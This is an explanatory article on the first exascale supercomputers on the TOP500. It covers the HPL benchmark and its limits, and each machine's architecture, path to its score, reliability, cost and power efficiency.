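# The first exascale supercomputers on the TOP500: Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan and JUPITER

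## What one exaflop on the TOP500 means

The TOP500 is a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners submit a benchmark result. It started in June 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Germany, and a new edition has come out every June and November since. A supercomputer consists of many computers, called nodes, that are connected by a fast network and work together on one problem. The list ranks supercomputers by speed in flop/s, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is an addition or a multiplication of two decimal numbers. A petaflop/s is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and an exaflop/s is 10<sup>18</sup>, or a billion billion.

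In June 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the list to pass one exaflop/s. Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California followed, then JUPITER at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany in November 2025. All four were publicly funded. In June 2026 a fifth machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, China, entered the list above them. The TOP500 ranks all five by their speed on one program, High Performance Linpack (HPL), so an exaflop on the list measures performance only on that task.

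### How the benchmark works

The Linpack benchmark requires a computer to solve n linear equations in n unknowns. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, introduced the original version. It first appeared in 1979 as an appendix to a software manual, with the times 23 computers took to solve 100 equations. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this original version "in some sense, an accident". The largest machines now solve tens of millions of equations at once.

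The method is ordinary elimination. Given 2x + y = 5 and 4x + 3y = 11, subtracting twice the first equation from the second leaves y = 1, and putting that back into the first gives x = 2. HPL does this with a matrix A, which is an n by n table of random numbers, and a column b of n more numbers for the right-hand sides. The program cuts the matrix into blocks and distributes them across the memory of all the nodes.

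Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues (2023) describe the following loop in *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures*. The program performs elimination within a narrow strip of columns at the left edge of the matrix. At each step, it moves the row with the largest available number to the top to keep rounding errors small. It sends the result to the other nodes and swaps the rows of the remaining columns to match. Then it updates everything to the right of the strip and below it with one very large matrix multiplication. It repeats these steps on the smaller remaining matrix until it has factored A into two triangular matrices (an "LU factorisation"), then solves for the unknowns by substitution. Most of the time goes into the matrix multiplications, regular work that modern processors do at close to full speed.

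The number of operations depends only on n. Eliminating the first unknown changes about n² numbers, at a cost of one multiplication and one subtraction each; the second changes about (n − 1)², and so on down to one. Those costs add up to two thirds of n³, and the substitutions at the end add a much smaller term, usually written as 2n². HPL divides this fixed count by the time t that the run took:

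$$\text{speed} = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}n^3 + 2n^2}{t}$$

With n = 24 million, the operation count is about 9.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The 2n² term contributes about one part in eight million of that count. At one exaflop/s, the run takes about 9,200 seconds, or 2.6 hours. The matrix alone takes up 4.6 petabytes of memory at eight bytes per number.

Real runs solve even larger systems. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aurora scored 1.012 exaflop/s on a system of 28,773,888 equations, using 9,234 nodes. The formula gives a run time of about 4.4 hours. Owners choose n, and TOP500 advises them to take the largest problem that fits in memory. Arithmetic grows with n³ and data only with n², so a bigger matrix gives the processors more to do with each number they fetch. This advantage fades towards the end of a run, as the remaining matrix shrinks and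 the nodes spend a growing share of their time passing data to one another.

A result counts only if the solution is correct. At the end of a run, HPL multiplies A by its solution, compares the result with b, and scales the difference by the rounding error expected for a problem of that size. A sample output in SCC23 Benchmarking's *HPL rules and validation* shows "PASSED" after this check. In another sample there, a small machine solved 102,144 equations in 514.92 seconds, a speed of 1,380 gigaflop/s. One exaflop/s is about 725,000 times faster.

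TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* also requires LU factorisation in 64-bit arithmetic. It bans matrix multiplication schemes that need fewer operations, solving at lower precision and then refining the answer, and imitating 64-bit arithmetic with integers. Speed is calculated by dividing the full operation count by the run time, so a scheme that skips operations, for example, would inflate the score by counting operations the machine never performed.

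A machine's Rmax is the best speed its owner measures on the Linpack benchmark, and it determines the machine's rank. TOP500 also lists Rpeak, the theoretical maximum, which it calculates by multiplying the number of operations the processors can complete per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. JUPITER's Rmax is 82% of its Rpeak, El Capitan's is 64% and Aurora's is 51%. These percentages are approximate because TOP500 uses advertised clock rates to calculate Rpeak, and chips may run faster or slower.

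### What the score leaves out

HPL counts operations on 64-bit numbers (double precision, or FP64), the norm in physical simulation. Training AI models mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, and the same chip runs much faster at that precision. LineShine's processor has a peak of 60.3 teraflop/s (trillions of operations per second) at 64 bits, 120.6 at 32 and 241.2 at 16. An "exaflop" can therefore mean very different things if the precision isn't given. Japan's Fugaku, which led the list in 2021 with 0.442 exaflop/s, was often called the first exascale supercomputer because its peak at lower precision exceeded one exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2021).

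A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, measures low-precision speed. It solves a problem like HPL's but does most of the arithmetic in low precision, then computes the remaining error in double precision and corrects the answer until it is as accurate as HPL's. HPL's rules forbid this shortcut, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

Another benchmark, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), addresses a common complaint that HPL overstates machines' performance. HPCG also uses 64-bit arithmetic, but on a sparse matrix, in which almost every entry is zero. Such matrices are typical of simulations in which each point in space interacts only with its neighbours. HPCG repeatedly improves a guess at the solution, and each pass does only a little arithmetic on each number it reads, so the processors spend most of the run waiting for data.

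Scores on the HPCG benchmark are far lower than on HPL. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), the June 2026 ranking, El Capitan reached 17.41 petaflop/s and Frontier 14.05, each about 1% of its HPL score. Aurora reached 5.61, about 0.6%, but it used only 4,096 of its 10,624 nodes. If speed rose in proportion to nodes, the whole machine would reach about 14.6, so its low rank is weak evidence against the design. JUPITER had submitted no result.

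Fugaku's results strengthen the complaint. It ranks ninth on the TOP500, with a quarter of El Capitan's HPL score, yet its 16.00 petaflop/s on HPCG is within 10% of El Capitan's and ahead of Frontier's. So for sparse problems, HPL can be a poor guide to the order of machines as well as their speed. Some real programs do run at HPCG-like rates. Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) describes a brain simulation that sustained 24.44 petaflop/s on most of LineShine's nodes, about 1% of that machine's HPL score.

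TOP500 acknowledges in its description of the benchmark that no single number can reflect a machine's overall performance, and it advises buyers to test their own applications. One argument for HPL is continuity. TOP500 set up the list to track trends, and a fixed method gives comparable numbers for every computer listed since 1993. Chalmers and colleagues, who work for the chipmaker AMD, add that HPL is an "incredibly useful stress test" because it strains arithmetic and network together for long periods while drawing nearly the most power the system can use. Finishing a four-hour run on 9,000 nodes is good evidence that a new machine can run reliably under heavy load, but a poor guide to how fast it will run a climate model.

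### Machines that never entered

Submission is voluntary. Owners run HPL themselves and send in the result, and the list's compilers cross-check their information and contact a random sample of sites to verify it. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, from November 2025, names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among the large centres that do not take part. Frontier was the first exascale machine on the list, but two Chinese machines may have reached one exaflop fifteen months earlier, so the record does not establish that it was "the first true exascale machine", as Chalmers and colleagues call it.

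In October 2021, The Next Platform reported, citing one unnamed source, that Sunway OceanLight, in Wuxi, and Tianhe-3 had both exceeded one exaflop/s on HPL that March. The next month, David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, told a supercomputing conference that OceanLight had sustained 1.05 exaflop/s out of a peak of 1.3, and Tianhe-3 had sustained 1.3 out of 1.7, according to DatacenterDynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*. His Tianhe-3 figures were second-hand. TOP500 acknowledged the reports that November and noted that nobody had submitted a result.

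There is also published evidence for OceanLight. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, simulated a quantum circuit on 107,520 nodes of the new Sunway machine at 1.2 exaflop/s. The simulation ran in single precision (32 bits), so it does not confirm the reported HPL score, but it shows that a machine of the right size existed and worked. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) lists 102,400 nodes with a double-precision peak of 13.824 teraflop/s each, or 1.4 exaflop/s in total. Its predecessor, Sunway TaihuLight, reached 74% of its peak on HPL. At the same percentage, OceanLight would reach 1.05 exaflop/s, which matches the reported score. That makes the report plausible, though someone could have calculated the number this way without running the benchmark.

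The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* quotes one expert as saying that the machines existed and had been operating for a while, but that the Chinese "have not run the benchmarks". On balance, OceanLight was very probably capable of an exaflop on HPL in 2021, but it is unconfirmed whether it achieved one. The evidence for Tianhe-3 is weaker.

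It is also uncertain why the centres did not submit their results. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*, Dongarra, who collects the HPL results for the list, says Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit. The Next Platform pointed to the timing, because the United States put the chip designers Phytium and Sunway, and the centres that host their machines, on a trade blacklist in April 2021, a month after the reported runs.

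*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports work on another Chinese system, the 5,632-node China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which it describes as exascale. The TOP500 still lists no such machine among its exascale systems.

### LineShine and the current ranking

In June 2026, LineShine became the first Chinese system to lead the list since TaihuLight in 2017. It scored 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL, about 80% of its peak, while drawing 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The run solved 37,647,359 equations in about four and a half hours.

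LineShine has only general-purpose processors (CPUs), whereas the other four systems get most of their speed from accelerators (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Each of LineShine's 22,680 nodes has two CPUs with 304 cores each. Dongarra explains that circuits for matrix multiplication sit inside the CPU, next to a small store of very fast memory and a larger, slower one. The builders have not disclosed who makes the chip, known as the LX2, but analysts at Jon Peddie Research attribute it to Huawei, as ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* reports.

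LineShine also leads on HPCG, with 22.00 petaflop/s, again 1% of its HPL score. On HPL-MxP it ranks fourth, at 7.92 exaflop/s, behind El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier. TOP500 attributes this to its lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators.

The top ten did not change in the November 2026 edition, and TOP500 (2026) recorded no other large system from China. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones on the full list. The table shows the five exascale machines in their November order, with HPCG scores from June.

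| Rank | System | Site | Rmax (exaflop/s) | Rpeak (exaflop/s) | Rmax as share of Rpeak | HPCG (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% | 22.00 |
| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, United States | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% | 17.41 |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge, United States | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% | 14.05 |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne, United States | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% | 5.61 (4,096 nodes) |
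| 5 | JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% | none submitted |

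## How the four machines were built and reached their scores

Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan and JUPITER each consist of thousands of liquid-cooled nodes joined by a fast network. Each node combines CPU cores with four or six accelerators, which do nearly all the arithmetic. On Frontier, accelerators supply over 98% of a node's peak speed, according to Chalmers and colleagues. The CPUs run the operating system, prepare data and distribute work.

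The three American machines all use Cray EX cabinets and the Slingshot network from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), but their processors differ. JUPITER comes from the French company Eviden and uses Nvidia's chips and network.

| System | Processors in each node | Nodes | First score of at least one exaflop/s | Latest score (exaflop/s) | Lists in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 1 AMD CPU, 4 AMD MI250X accelerators | 9,856 | 1.102 (June 2022) | 1.353 | 5 |
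| Aurora | 2 Intel Xeon Max CPUs, 6 Intel Max 1550 accelerators | 10,624 | 1.012 (May 2024) | 1.012 | 0 |
| El Capitan | 4 AMD MI300A (CPU and accelerator in one package) | about 11,000 | 1.742 (November 2024) | 1.809 | 3 |
| JUPITER | 4 Nvidia GH200 (CPU and accelerator on one module) | about 5,900 | 1.000 (November 2025) | 1.000 | 0 |

### Frontier

On 7 May 2019, Oak Ridge announced its contract for Frontier with AMD and Cray, which HPE later bought. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) reports that few if any scientific programs could have used an exascale machine at the time.

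*Frontier* (Atchley, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023), the laboratory's account of the design, compares the machine with a 2008 study for DARPA, the US military's research agency. That study expected an exascale computer to need about a billion cores running at 1 GHz. Frontier reached exascale with accelerators. It started with 9,408 nodes and 37,632 accelerators, each with 220 compute units that run 64 threads each. This gives about 530 million threads, each able to complete two operations per clock cycle.

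Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor. Together, the accelerators in a node can read their memory 64 times as fast as the CPU can read its own. The designers therefore expected programs to keep their data on the accelerators, so they attached the network cards to the accelerators. In earlier machines, the network cards connected to the CPU.

Frontier's nodes form groups of 128. Within a group, every switch has a direct link to every other, and each group has direct links to all the other groups. This "dragonfly" layout needs about half the ports and cables of the network in Summit, Oak Ridge's previous machine, but it provides less bandwidth between groups. Atchley and colleagues measured about 17.5 gigabytes per second for each network card when data stayed within a group, but only about 3 when all of it had to cross between groups.

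Frontier passed one exaflop/s just in time for the June 2022 list, after a last-minute scramble described in insideHPC's *OLCF's Doug Kothe on Pushing Frontier Across the Exascale Line* (2022). In ORNL's *The Journey to Frontier*, Scott Atchley, the project's chief technical officer, recalls watching overnight runs stall and crash, and napping between failures, until one finished above one exaflop/s. "It felt like a miracle," Atchley said. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) announced the score of 1.102 exaflop/s on 30 May.

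The Next Platform reported that the run used 9,248 nodes, which exactly matches the 8,730,112 cores in the TOP500 entry. The list counts each CPU core and each accelerator compute unit as a "core", so a Frontier node has 944. By June 2024 the score had risen to 1.206 exaflop/s, while the core count in TOP500's summary had fallen to 8,699,904, or 9,216 nodes. Each node was about 10% faster than in 2022, so the whole gain came from running the same hardware better.

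Frontier's score rose again in November 2024, to 1.353 exaflop/s. Inspenet, a trade site, attributes the rise to 400 additional nodes and better mathematical libraries. *Towards exascale fully relativistic pseudopotential density functional theory calculations* (2026) reports that the enlarged machine has 9,856 nodes. Even if the November run used all of them, it had only 7% more nodes than the June run, but the score rose by 12%, so software and settings must account for the rest. By then El Capitan had taken first place, which Frontier had held for five lists.

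The Energy Department judged Frontier both by HPL and by speed targets for scientific programs, including a fifty-fold gain over machines of about 20 petaflop/s. All five programs that Atchley and colleagues list against that target exceeded it, but the gains did not come from hardware alone. EXAALT, which simulates materials for fusion reactors, ran 398 times faster on Frontier than on an older machine. Its developers had rewritten the main calculation, which made it about 25 times faster on a single older accelerator.

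### Aurora

Aurora took almost ten years from announcement to opening. In April 2015, the Energy Department and Intel announced a machine with a peak of 180 petaflop/s for 2018. It was to use Knights Hill, the next chip in Intel's Xeon Phi line, which put many small CPU cores on one processor. Intel planned to make Knights Hill on its 10-nanometre process, but that process ran years late, and in November 2017 the company cancelled the chip. By then the department had replanned Aurora as an exascale machine for 2021.

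The new plan depended on two chips that did not exist yet. Ponte Vecchio, which Intel now sells as the Max 1550, was its first accelerator for data centres, and Sapphire Rapids was a CPU. In July 2020, Intel told investors that defects had put its next manufacturing process, then called 7-nanometre, about a year behind its target. Ponte Vecchio was to use that process, so Intel moved production of the accelerator's main computing chips to TSMC in Taiwan. The release of Sapphire Rapids also slipped, from 2021 to January 2023. The failures in 2017 and 2020 both happened because Intel had designed Aurora around a manufacturing process that it had not yet made work.

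Intel and Argonne finished installing Aurora's nodes in June 2023. That November, Aurora entered the TOP500 in second place with 585 petaflop/s, from a run on 5,439 nodes. In May 2024 its score nearly doubled to 1.012 exaflop/s (AIwire, *Aurora Breaks into Exascale, but Can't Get to the Frontier of HPC*, 2024), but it stayed second. Argonne opened it to general users on 27 January 2025, more than three years behind the 2021 plan and about seven years behind the original one, although its peak speed is roughly eleven times that of the 2015 design.

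*Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine with 10,624 nodes and 63,744 accelerators, each with over 100 billion transistors. Each node has eight network cards, twice as many as on Frontier, but they connect through the CPUs, which slows data sent from the accelerators. *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (Ibeid, Sakarda and colleagues, 2025) reports that four cards sent about 90 gigabytes per second from CPU memory but about 70 from the accelerators, and attributes the loss to conversion between two generations of connector.

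#### The 87% run

Aurora's score comes from 9,234 nodes, or 87% of the machine. The team first tested the network in stages, from single nodes to switches, groups and the whole system. It took faulty links out of service, then ran HPL on nodes that had passed. The largest network test before the HPL runs covered 9,658 nodes, so the other 13% of the machine was probably left out because too few nodes were healthy at the same time.

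Aurora would not have ranked higher if it had used those nodes. Ibeid and colleagues give scores for nine runs on 5,439 to 9,234 nodes, and the speed per node varied by only about 4% among them. At the same speed per node, all 10,624 nodes would have reached about 1.16 exaflop/s, still below Frontier's 1.206 at the time.

Both papers report a "scaling efficiency" of 78.84% for the run, although Aurora's Rmax is only 51% of its Rpeak. The run achieved 110 teraflop/s per node, so 78.84% implies a reference speed of 139 teraflop/s. That is far too low to be the theoretical peak, which is what Ibeid and colleagues call it. Allen and colleagues call it the "expected" peak, which fits better, since they measured 145 teraflop/s on a single node running HPL alone. The 78.84% therefore mainly reflects the speed that nodes lose when they work together.

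The 51% is also misleading because the listed peak of 1.98 exaflop/s appears to cover the whole machine, not just the nodes used in the run. Aurora's TOP500 entry lists 9,264,128 cores, which at 872 per node is exactly 10,624 nodes. Measured against the peak of the 9,234 nodes in the run, the score is about 59%.

At its maximum clock speed, Aurora would meet the two-exaflop peak that Intel had promised, but it narrowly misses it under sustained load. Each accelerator can perform 32,768 double-precision operations per clock cycle, so at the maximum of 1.6 GHz all the accelerators together would have a peak of 3.3 exaflop/s. TOP500's lower figure corresponds to a clock speed of roughly 0.9 GHz and is closer to what the chips can sustain. Allen and colleagues measured 29.2 teraflop/s per accelerator in matrix multiplication, or 1.86 exaflop/s for the full set.

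For simulations, the aim was again a fifty-fold gain over a 20-petaflop machine. Three of the four simulation programs that Allen and colleagues tested reached it. The fourth, the fluid-dynamics benchmark Nekbone, ran only 22 times faster because its speed depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

### El Capitan

El Capitan, which Livermore runs for the US nuclear weapons programme, entered the list in first place in November 2024. TOP500's *November 2024* (2024) gives its score as 1.742 exaflop/s. Each node has four MI300A processors, each with 24 CPU cores and 228 accelerator compute units. The entry's total of 11,039,616 cores includes the compute units, so it corresponds to 10,952 nodes. Each node delivered 159 teraflop/s, about a third more than a Frontier node did in 2022.

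The main change from Frontier is the memory. On Frontier, a program that uses both the CPU and the accelerator has to copy data between their separate memories, over a link with about 1/45 the speed of the accelerator's memory. In the MI300A, the CPU and accelerator share a single high-bandwidth memory, so each can use the other's results without copying them. This helps programs that switch often between the two, and lets programmers move old code to the accelerator piece by piece. It matters less for HPL, which spends most of its time on accelerator work.

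The disadvantage is lower memory capacity. Each MI300A has 128 gigabytes, so a node of four has 512. A Frontier node has the same amount plus another 512 gigabytes of slower, ordinary memory. Livermore accepted the lower capacity in exchange for speed and simpler programming.

A new run raised El Capitan's score to 1.809 exaflop/s a year later. The machine led three lists before LineShine overtook it in June 2026.

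### JUPITER

JUPITER reached one exaflop/s with by far the fewest nodes, at about 170 teraflop/s each. Each node holds four Nvidia GH200 Grace Hopper modules, which each connect a 72-core CPU to an accelerator over a fast link. Unlike in the MI300A, the CPU and accelerator have separate memories, though each can read the other's directly.

Jülich first submitted a result from a partial system, which scored 793.4 petaflop/s and took fourth place in June 2025. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, inaugurated JUPITER on 5 September. On the November list, JUPITER reached 1.000 exaflop/s, just enough to count as exascale. Its score has not changed since.

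That result came only from JUPITER's accelerator nodes, which form the "Booster". The design also includes a "Cluster" of about 1,300 CPU-only nodes for programs that run poorly on accelerators. The Cluster was still missing when the Booster reached its exaflop, because it depends on Rhea1, a new European processor. SiPearl, the French company that designs Rhea1, sent it for manufacture only in 2025, years later than planned. The Cluster would add little to the HPL score, but without it JUPITER suits a narrower range of programs than its planners intended.

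### Failures and repairs

In a machine with tens of thousands of processors, something breaks every few hours. Justin Whitt, programme director of the Oak Ridge computing facility, said in 2022 that the time between failures on a system of Frontier's size "is hours, it's not days", according to Tom's Hardware's *World's Fastest Supercomputer Can't Run a Day Without Failure*. A year later, Atchley and colleagues wrote that Frontier "struggles" with reliability. The DARPA study had projected a failure every four hours even if parts became ten times more reliable, and Frontier was doing little better. Memory and power supplies were leading causes of failure. The team hoped to eventually extend the time between failures to eight to twelve hours.

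*Multi-stage Approach for Identifying Defective Hardware in Frontier*, by Hagerty, Warner and Webb, describes how staff searched for defective parts. From September 2022, they repeatedly ran a version of the atom-simulation program LAMMPS that was known to provoke faults. When a job failed, they ran smaller and smaller jobs on the suspect nodes until they had isolated one part. In one test, 17 of 50 one-hour jobs on 4,096 nodes failed. With the accelerators' memory slowed by a third, 11 of 50 failed, too small a difference to show that the slower setting helped. The campaign found 19 cases of defective hardware.

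A second campaign, from June 2023, used a cosmology program. Staff traced a run of power faults to one type of component and replaced it. Hagerty and colleagues report that power faults fell from 20 in one phase to 5 in a later one. Jobs used 4,000 to 9,072 nodes in the earlier phase and 2,500 in the later one, so smaller jobs explain part of the drop.

Some faults are much harder to find. One node failed only one test, in about 10% of attempts, and left no useful trace in the logs. To find such faults, technicians move parts one at a time into a healthy node until the fault appears there. Frontier also tests idle nodes automatically. It completed 1.9 million of these tests between October 2023 and April 2024. They exposed problems on 99 nodes, not counting a suspected software bug that slowed a memory test.

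The more recent *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (Graziani, Lusch and Messer, 2026) estimates that Frontier suffers 2 failures per 100,000 node-hours, where a node-hour is one node running for one hour. At that rate, a job on all of the original 9,408 nodes would fail about every five hours, still short of the eight hours Frontier's builders hoped for. The failure rate in the LAMMPS test was about five times as high, but that program was chosen to cause trouble, so reliability has probably improved by less than this difference suggests.

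At Frontier's failure rate, an HPL run like Aurora's, which took 4.4 hours on 9,234 nodes, would have about a 45% chance of finishing without a node failure.

Scientific programs protect themselves by saving their state at intervals, known as checkpointing, and restarting from the last save after a failure. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely loses more work. When failures are infrequent, the best interval is approximately

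$$u = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{R}}$$

where c is the cost of one save in node-hours and R is the number of failures per node-hour. For a job on 2,000 Frontier nodes, a save costs 37 node-hours, or about 67 seconds on every node. The best interval is 1,925 node-hours, just under an hour of running time.

Graziani and colleagues calculate that if every job did this, 95.7% of Frontier's computing time would go to useful work. With no intermediate saves at all, the share would still be 91.4%, because many jobs are small or short enough to finish without a failure. The 95.7% figure is optimistic because it assumes that users choose the best interval. Saving five times too often or too rarely would lower the share by about five percentage points.

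Allen and colleagues give no failure rate for Aurora, writing only that it is in line with those of recent large AI training systems. Much of the repair work is automatic. Software collects error reports and counts repeated faults against each component. When the count passes a set limit, the software runs diagnostics, attempts a repair or opens a ticket for a replacement. Some faults produce wrong numbers without an error message, so Argonne tests idle nodes with calculations whose exact answers it knows, and runs a random selection of these tests before every job.

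## What the machines cost and how much power they draw

In 2019, the US Energy Department announced the contracts for its three exascale machines: over $500 million for Aurora in March, more than $600 million for Frontier in May and $600 million for El Capitan in August. JUPITER's contract with its suppliers was worth €273 million. The €500 million usually given as its cost includes six years of operation.

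### What each price covers

The U.S. Department of Energy (2019) valued the Frontier award to Cray at more than $600 million "for the system and technology development", so part of the money went into designing parts that did not exist yet. HPE, which bought Cray, has since sold the same design to others, including the Italian energy company Eni, whose HPC6 machine ranks eighth on the TOP500 (2026) list.

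El Capitan's $600 million contract was for building the machine, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019). The contract required more than 1.5 exaflop/s, which the machine has exceeded. The price excludes upgrades to Livermore's computing centre, which was not ready for an exascale machine. The laboratory raised the centre's electricity supply from 45 to 85 megawatts (MW) and more than doubled its cooling capacity. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan* reports that this project finished in 2022, under its $100 million budget. Only part of that cost belongs to El Capitan, because the new supply can power a second exascale machine at the same time.

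JUPITER belongs to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a public body that buys supercomputers for Europe. EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023) gives €273 million as the cost of acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance. Jülich's announcement, Helmholtz's *Europe’s Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks* (2023), gives €500 million as the cost of the system and an expected six years of operation. The European Union pays €250 million of this, and Germany's research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay €125 million each.

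The remaining €227 million, beyond the supplier contract, goes to electricity, staff and other expenses, according to Schöne's *Exascale computer Jupiter*, an article for the German technology site heise online. It is less clear whether the total includes the building. Schöne counts the data centre in *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated*, while Jülich's announcement mentions only the system and its operation. Jülich had planned a multi-storey building but dropped it when construction costs rose. It put JUPITER in about 50 prefabricated containers instead, which the head of construction called faster and cheaper.

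The table divides each price by the machine's latest HPL score.

| System | Published price | What it covers | Price per exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | over $600 million | machine and technology development | $443 million |
| El Capitan | $600 million | machine | $332 million |
| Aurora | over $500 million | machine | $494 million |
| JUPITER, supplier contract | €273 million | machine, installation and maintenance | €273 million |
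| JUPITER, total | €500 million | the above plus six years of operation | €500 million |

These figures are only a rough guide. Two of the American prices are minimums, and Frontier's score includes about 400 nodes that Oak Ridge added years after the announcement. Aurora's score comes from only 87% of its nodes. Dividing by theoretical peak instead puts Aurora at about $250 million per exaflop/s, below Frontier's $290 million. JUPITER also benefited from large improvements in processors, because EuroHPC JU signed its contract in October 2023, more than four years after the American ones.

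### Aurora's two contracts and Intel's write-off

The 2015 version of Aurora was to cost far less. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Introducing Aurora* describes a $200 million award for a machine with a peak of 180 petaflop/s. The same contract also covered Theta, an interim machine of about 8 petaflop/s, according to Scientific Computing World's *Intel and Cray to build next-generation US supercomputer*. At that price per petaflop/s, a peak of one exaflop/s would have cost just over $1 billion. The U.S. Department of Energy (2019) valued the new contract at over $500 million for one exaflop/s. Intel delivered a peak of 1.98 exaflop/s, so each exaflop/s cost about a quarter of the 2015 price.

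Argonne may not have paid the full amount. In October 2021, Intel said its federal subsidiary would write off $300 million. The Next Platform presumed that this was part of the revenue from Aurora. When asked about it, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, attributed the charge to changes in the project's timeline and specifications, and to accounting rules that apply when Intel delivers the hardware. He expected Intel to reverse some of it the following year.

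In 2023, The Next Platform speculated that Argonne might be getting Aurora for a net $200 million, the original price. Gelsinger's answer ties the charge to Aurora but does not show that the government paid less, because a company also records a loss when a project costs more to complete than the customer will pay. Without evidence of a refund or a price cut, $500 million is the safer figure.

### The 20-megawatt target

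Engineers had feared that an exascale machine would need hundreds of megawatts, as much as a power station produces. In 2013, the United States set a target of one exaflop/s (10<sup>18</sup> operations per second) within 20 MW, which requires 50 gigaflops per watt. Japan's Fugaku delivers about 15 gigaflops per watt, and at that rate an exaflop/s would take 68 MW.

TOP500 publishes the power each machine drew during its benchmark run. The last column below shows how much power each would draw at exactly one exaflop/s with the same efficiency.

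| System | HPL score (exaflop/s) | Power (MW) | Gigaflops per watt | Power per exaflop/s (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55.0 | 18.2 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26.2 | 38.2 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 29.7 | 60.9 | 16.4 |
| JUPITER | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 15.8 |

Frontier, El Capitan and JUPITER all exceed 50 gigaflops per watt, as does LineShine at 52. Only JUPITER draws less than 20 MW. Frontier and El Capitan draw more because they are larger than the target required; at 20 MW, a machine as efficient as El Capitan would still deliver 1.22 exaflop/s. Aurora misses both targets, drawing nearly twice 20 MW for almost exactly one exaflop/s.

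JUPITER's lead over El Capitan in energy efficiency is only 4%, and a difference in how their power was measured could account for it. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* lists JUPITER's power as a Level 1 measurement, the least demanding of three levels, whereas El Capitan's entry from November 2024 is at Level 2.

Size also lowers efficiency a little. The Green500, which TOP500 publishes alongside the main list, ranks machines by gigaflops per watt. Its June 2026 leader, KAIROS in Toulouse, has the same architecture as JUPITER but an HPL score of only 3 petaflop/s. KAIROS reaches 73.3 gigaflops per watt, and JUPITER is 14% less efficient. A small HPE machine with El Capitan's processors reaches 66.3, and El Capitan is about 8% less efficient than that.

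### Why Aurora uses so much

According to Allen and colleagues, a busy accelerator in an Aurora node draws about 500 watts and a busy CPU about 350. The node's six accelerators and two CPUs therefore account for 3.7 of the 3.8 kilowatts it draws in normal use. At 3.8 kilowatts each, the 9,234 nodes in the benchmark run would account for 35.1 MW of the 38.7 MW measured.

The network accounts for part of the remaining 3.6 MW. Aurora has about 5,600 switches, which typically draw 160 watts each, or 0.9 MW in total. The nodes may also have drawn more than usual, since their design allows a sustained 4 kilowatts each. At that level, they would add 1.8 MW.

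The same paper's speed measurements allow an estimate of where efficiency is lost. The first four rows below are approximate because they use the normal power ratings.

| What is running | Speed | Power | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator multiplying matrices | 29.2 teraflop/s | 0.5 kW | 58 |
| Six accelerators, with the whole node's power | 175 teraflop/s | 3.8 kW | 46 |
| One node running HPL alone | 145 teraflop/s | 3.8 kW | 38 |
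| One node's share of the full HPL run | 110 teraflop/s | 3.8 kW | 29 |
| The full run, with measured power | 1.012 exaflop/s | 38.7 MW | 26 |

Several steps contribute to the result, and the largest loss, about a quarter, comes when thousands of nodes have to work together. But a single node also falls well short of the target of 50 gigaflops per watt, so a perfect network would not have been enough to reach it. Even an accelerator doing only matrix multiplication is slightly less efficient than the whole of El Capitan.

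The accelerator's design is probably part of the reason. Intel gave it separate circuits for matrix multiplication, but they work only at lower precision, so double-precision work runs on the general vector units. Allen and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that it helps a broader range of scientific programs, many of which do little matrix multiplication. HPL, however, consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication. The AMD and Nvidia accelerators in the other three machines have matrix circuits that also work at double precision.

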